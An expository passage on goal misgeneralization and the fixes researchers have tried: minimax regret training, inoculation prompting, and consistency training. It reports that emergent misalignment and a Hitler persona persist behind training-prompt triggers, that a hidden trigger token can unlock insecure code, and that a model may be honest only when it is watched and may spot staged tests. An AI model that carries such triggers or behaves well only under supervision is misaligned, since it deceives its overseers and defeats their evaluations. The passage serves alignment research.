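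If Carlsmith is right, a system could be safe without sharing human biases about colour, shape or much else. But he thinks people find it harder to predict how strange motives will apply in a new situation. That matters because a system must behave safely the first time it has a real opportunity to do serious damage, when nobody has been able to test it in exactly those conditions. Much as in the original argument about designers and their examples, a shared bias helps people anticipate what a system has learned from its training, though it doesn't make the system's motives good. Careful testing could provide some of the same foresight for a system with unfamiliar biases.

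Human-likeness matters most when a system has to extend a human concept to cases that people have never considered. Carlsmith's main example in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is manipulation. We already find it hard to say when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative, and the question is much harder for a system that can predict exactly how each person will react to every possible wording. The system can't always ask people, because they may not understand the case and the way it words the question may determine their answer. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse after reflection.

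A learner that understands every past example of manipulation could therefore still extend the concept in a way people would reject. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become able to reason about such cases as people would, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. He doesn't think the match must be exact. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the situations that count, and a machine whose idea of honesty differs somewhat from theirs might be too. Still, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems more intelligent than people to refuse power if those systems' motives are deeply unfamiliar, and he wants developers to stop doing so as soon as they can.

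## The case for changing the training instead

Developers can also deal with ambiguous examples by adding others that distinguish the intended rule from its rivals, or by telling the learner about the spurious cue. The learner's own biases then matter less. In the last zib example, the biased learner still gave the wrong meaning a 17% chance after seeing one blue triangle. Each further blue triangle multiplies the odds of the right meaning by 19. After three blue triangles, the chance of the wrong meaning is below 0.1%, even though the learner started with the same bias.

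Varied examples can break confounds that nobody has noticed. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the rule and matches the relevant cue in a random half of all examples. The chance that it matches in all 30 examples of a training set is about one in a billion. Even with a million such features, the chance that any of them matches every time is about 1 in 1,000. This works only for features that vary, though. CoinRun's levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end.

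### Training on the worst levels

Sometimes separating examples exist but are so rare that an agent loses almost nothing by getting them wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make these examples matter more in training. Suppose 1% of a game's levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, and an agent pursuing the proxy loses 1 point in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.01 points per level. Training never finds exactly the best agent, and if it stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may produce this agent.

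The alternative is to judge the agent by its worst level. For an agent π in a level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the reward an agent can expect in that level, and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. The proxy agent's regret is 0 in 99% of levels, but its worst-case regret is 1, fifty times the tolerance of 0.02. *Minimax regret* training seeks the agent with the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high for it to train on. If an agent ignored the coin, the adversary would soon fill the agent's training with levels where the coin was somewhere else.

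An adversary that only minimized reward would work less well, since it could choose a maze with no way through, where every agent scores 0 and none can learn anything. Regret in such a maze is also 0, because no agent could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of training, allowing both to miss their target by a small amount ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the share of separating levels in ordinary training is at most ε, some agent comes within ε of the best average reward but still pursues the proxy perfectly after training. With minimax regret, any agent within ε of the target also comes within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture of levels. The target is 0 because an ideal agent that can see which level it is in has no regret anywhere. An agent that misses the target by at most ε therefore has at most ε of regret in each level, and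 so at most ε on average over any mixture.

The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias. The second theorem holds for any inductive bias, so training for minimax regret is a real alternative to giving agents human biases.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-world games in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no separating levels and with only separating levels.

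| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In most cases, the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when a smaller share of levels separated the goals. In the corner game, 1% was enough for all of them. The best version learned the intended goal in all three games at every share above zero, but it used an algorithm that solved each maze to supply the exact best reward.

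Without that help, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, and the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. Suppose an agent could earn 1 in some level but has never earned more than 0.2, and still earns 0.2. Its estimated regret is 0, so the adversary passes over a level where the agent still has much to learn, which creates a learning trap much like the one in the bee task. This happened in the game with keys and chests, where the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

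The method also needs separating levels. When the adversary could create them by editing levels, the method prevented misgeneralization even though the original training set contained none. When the adversary could only copy and vary levels it had already found, the method did worse as separating levels became rarer. The reward must also be right in those levels. If designers had never checked the reward when the coin was away from the wall, an adversary might train the agent hardest in the situations where the reward was wrong.

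### Telling the learner about the cue

Developers of language models often can't redesign their examples this way, because they train on large collections of text that would be expensive to correct. *Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions in the training examples but not the answers. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes the spurious cue. Developers remove that prompt when they use the model. Two teams described the technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

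Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Because the two traits always occurred together, the examples didn't show that a developer might want only one. Without inoculation, the model used both traits when answering unrelated questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization.

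In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on a spurious cue. They trained Llama 3 8B to score how positive restaurant reviews were, from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

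The researchers tested six inoculation prompts, with at least ten training runs for each result. The best prompt, "reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others" in paraphrase, recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the spurious cue. Prompts with the same claim about food or shoe size worked much less well, so the description had to be accurate. Telling the model only at test time that scores didn't depend on the category made little difference.

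Before any fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each prompt made the model favour reviews that mentioned ambiance. Across nine prompts, including neutral and irrelevant ones, the strength of this effect correlated at 0.90 with how well the prompt worked in training. In their experiments on other unwanted behaviours, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt could matter a great deal. One experiment trained a model on maths conversations in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with users. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines a rebuilt version of this task and finds that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake,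 so reducing the habit of agreeing didn't teach them a better rule.

### A resemblance to blocking

Both teams explain the technique in similar terms. If a prompt already makes the model do what the training example shows, Wichers and colleagues argue, training puts little pressure on the model to adopt that behaviour in general. They sketch this as a formula, which reduces to:

change in trait without the prompt = k × (level that training rewards − level the prompt already elicits)

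The constant k measures how much of the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training examples always show a trait and k is 0.5. If the training prompt already elicits the trait 80% of the time, the trait rises by only 10 percentage points on ordinary prompts. If the training prompt never elicits it, the trait rises by 50 points.

This has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule. Inoculation can therefore be interpreted as a kind of blocking, in which the ordinary context is a new cue that gains little associative strength because the training prompt already predicts the outcome. One of Tan and colleagues' experiments followed the same two stages as Kamin's. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers with the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt worked about as well for inoculation as one that mentioned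 Spanish. A matching prompt about "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capitals, worked less well.

The interpretation also suggests a side effect. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the training prompt starts with a strength of 0.9 for an unwanted trait and 0 for a wanted one. The ordinary context starts at 0 for both. Rescorla and Wagner's rule then gives these final strengths for the ordinary context alone, if each new wording counts as a separate cue:

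| Prompt during training | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 1 |
| The same prompt every time | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A new wording every time | 1 | 0.1 |

A fixed prompt also becomes partly associated with the wanted trait, which weakens that trait when the prompt is absent. Varying the prompt's wording during training restores the wanted trait, because only the ordinary context is then present every time, but it also lets more of the unwanted trait through. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports changes in the same directions in language models. Training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, could keep a trait from appearing when the prompt was absent, and rephrasing the inoculation prompts brought back both wanted and unwanted traits.

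These similarities don't show that the mechanism is the same. A language model responds to what a prompt means as well as to how often it has occurred with an outcome, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't represent meaning.

### Traits that persist behind a trigger

Under either explanation, the unwanted trait remains tied to the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the trait comes back. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

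In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions included an instruction to use an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. When the prompt was restored, the nine models where inoculation had worked claimed to be Hitler close to 100% of the time.

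Other prompts triggered the persona too. Some models claimed to be Hitler up to 90% of the time after the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. In models trained with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only after prompts very close to the original.

The responses to these prompts make more sense if we treat the training prompt as a new source of confounded examples. Its meaning, topic and particular words all occurred with the trait every time, so training didn't establish which of them would become the trigger. The model's inductive bias determined that, and the designers had only moved the ambiguity from the task to the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some evidence about this bias. In Qwen2.5 models,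 a trait returned more strongly when a prompt put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity between internal states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational.

In EXIT, people likewise learn to ignore a cue only when certain other cues are present. That can be useful when the context determines what matters. Here the context is an accident of training, and a developer who writes an innocent instruction can't easily tell whether it is a trigger.

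Adding good examples can have the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had taught the model to link harmful behavior to fish. Preventing that would have required safe fish recipes too.

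Training conditions affect how often restoring the training prompt produces misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 gave them 11.6% of the time after training on false answers it had written itself, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning. Using self-written answers and including the reasoning are both closer to how Anthropic uses the technique. Dubiński and colleagues note that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and is now used in training Claude. But those tests left out the training prompt, so they wouldn't have found a trait that depended on it.

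A possible remedy is to break the new confound as well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that show the unwanted trait. It pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, irrelevant statements and prompts that say the opposite, and reports that fewer prompts then trigger the trait. If training pairs an opposite instruction with good behaviour, the words it shares with the inoculation prompt no longer predict the bad behaviour.

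### Ignoring helpful cues

Developers can also train a model directly to ignore a cue. Language models often change a correct answer when a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way with and without such a remark. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

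All four methods made the models less likely to follow the kind of remark used in training, but also less likely to follow remarks that were right. Gupta and colleagues measured harmful influence on questions the model could answer correctly by itself, and helpful influence on questions it got wrong. Helpful influence fell 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as harmful influence, except for one method on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because harmful influence had hardly changed. When they compared right and wrong suggestions on the same questions, the influence of both fell by about the same amount.

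The effect also depended on the remark's position. In training, the remark always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. The attention heads that carried the suggestion to the answer before training still did so afterwards. Resetting them corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that the remarks caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

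A learner with selective attention, such as ALCOVE, would keep attending to suggestions that were right 80% of the time, because ignoring them would increase its errors. Consistency training would still suppress them, because it compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without the suggestion, regardless of which is correct. The difference is less stark with the training data used here, because only about 20% of the suggestions were right, and a person learning from the same questions might also have started ignoring them.

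Taking correctness into account wasn't enough by itself. Gupta and colleagues used the true answers to choose what the model learned from, but this mostly weakened the effect on right and wrong suggestions alike. They point to a more promising result by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right. Because their training included both kinds of suggestion, telling them apart helped the models earn rewards.

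### Confounds nobody noticed

Inoculation works best when developers know what they want the model not to learn. The researchers could name ambiance in the restaurant-review prompt because they had introduced that spurious cue themselves. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, points out that to write a specific prompt, developers must already know how a model will exploit its reward. The prompt also has to produce the unwanted behaviour in the original model, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to do so, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

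A general description of the problem is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different sets of examples. In another test, the model learned to write insecure code when the prompt contained a hidden trigger token. A training prompt that mentioned an unusual token, without identifying it, prevented most of the resulting misalignment. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. Developers therefore need to know what kind of problem to expect, but they may not need to know its details.

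Minimax regret requires less foresight, because the adversary can find levels that separate the goals even if nobody has identified the proxy. But designers still decide which levels are possible. The maze agents that found yellow lines by looking only at green values would have had no regret in any maze where the line was yellow. An adversary could have exposed them only if the designers had allowed the colours to vary.

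Large collections of training text contain many such accidents. Dubiński and colleagues cite research by Murray and colleagues, who traced unwanted behaviour in leading models to chance associations between the format of training examples and their content. Tools that search for these associations can help, but they can miss some. Where a confound remains, what the learner learns depends on its biases, so there is still reason to want it to share the designer's biases.

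Some goals may be hard to separate even after someone has noticed the problem. An honest model and one that is honest only under supervision behave alike whenever they know someone is checking. Developers can stage situations that look unsupervised, but a capable model may recognize them. When no available training situation separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that learn to detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, though asking carries a penalty. Such an agent has to recognize when the examples no longer settle which goal its designers meant, but it doesn't have to guess that goal correctly.
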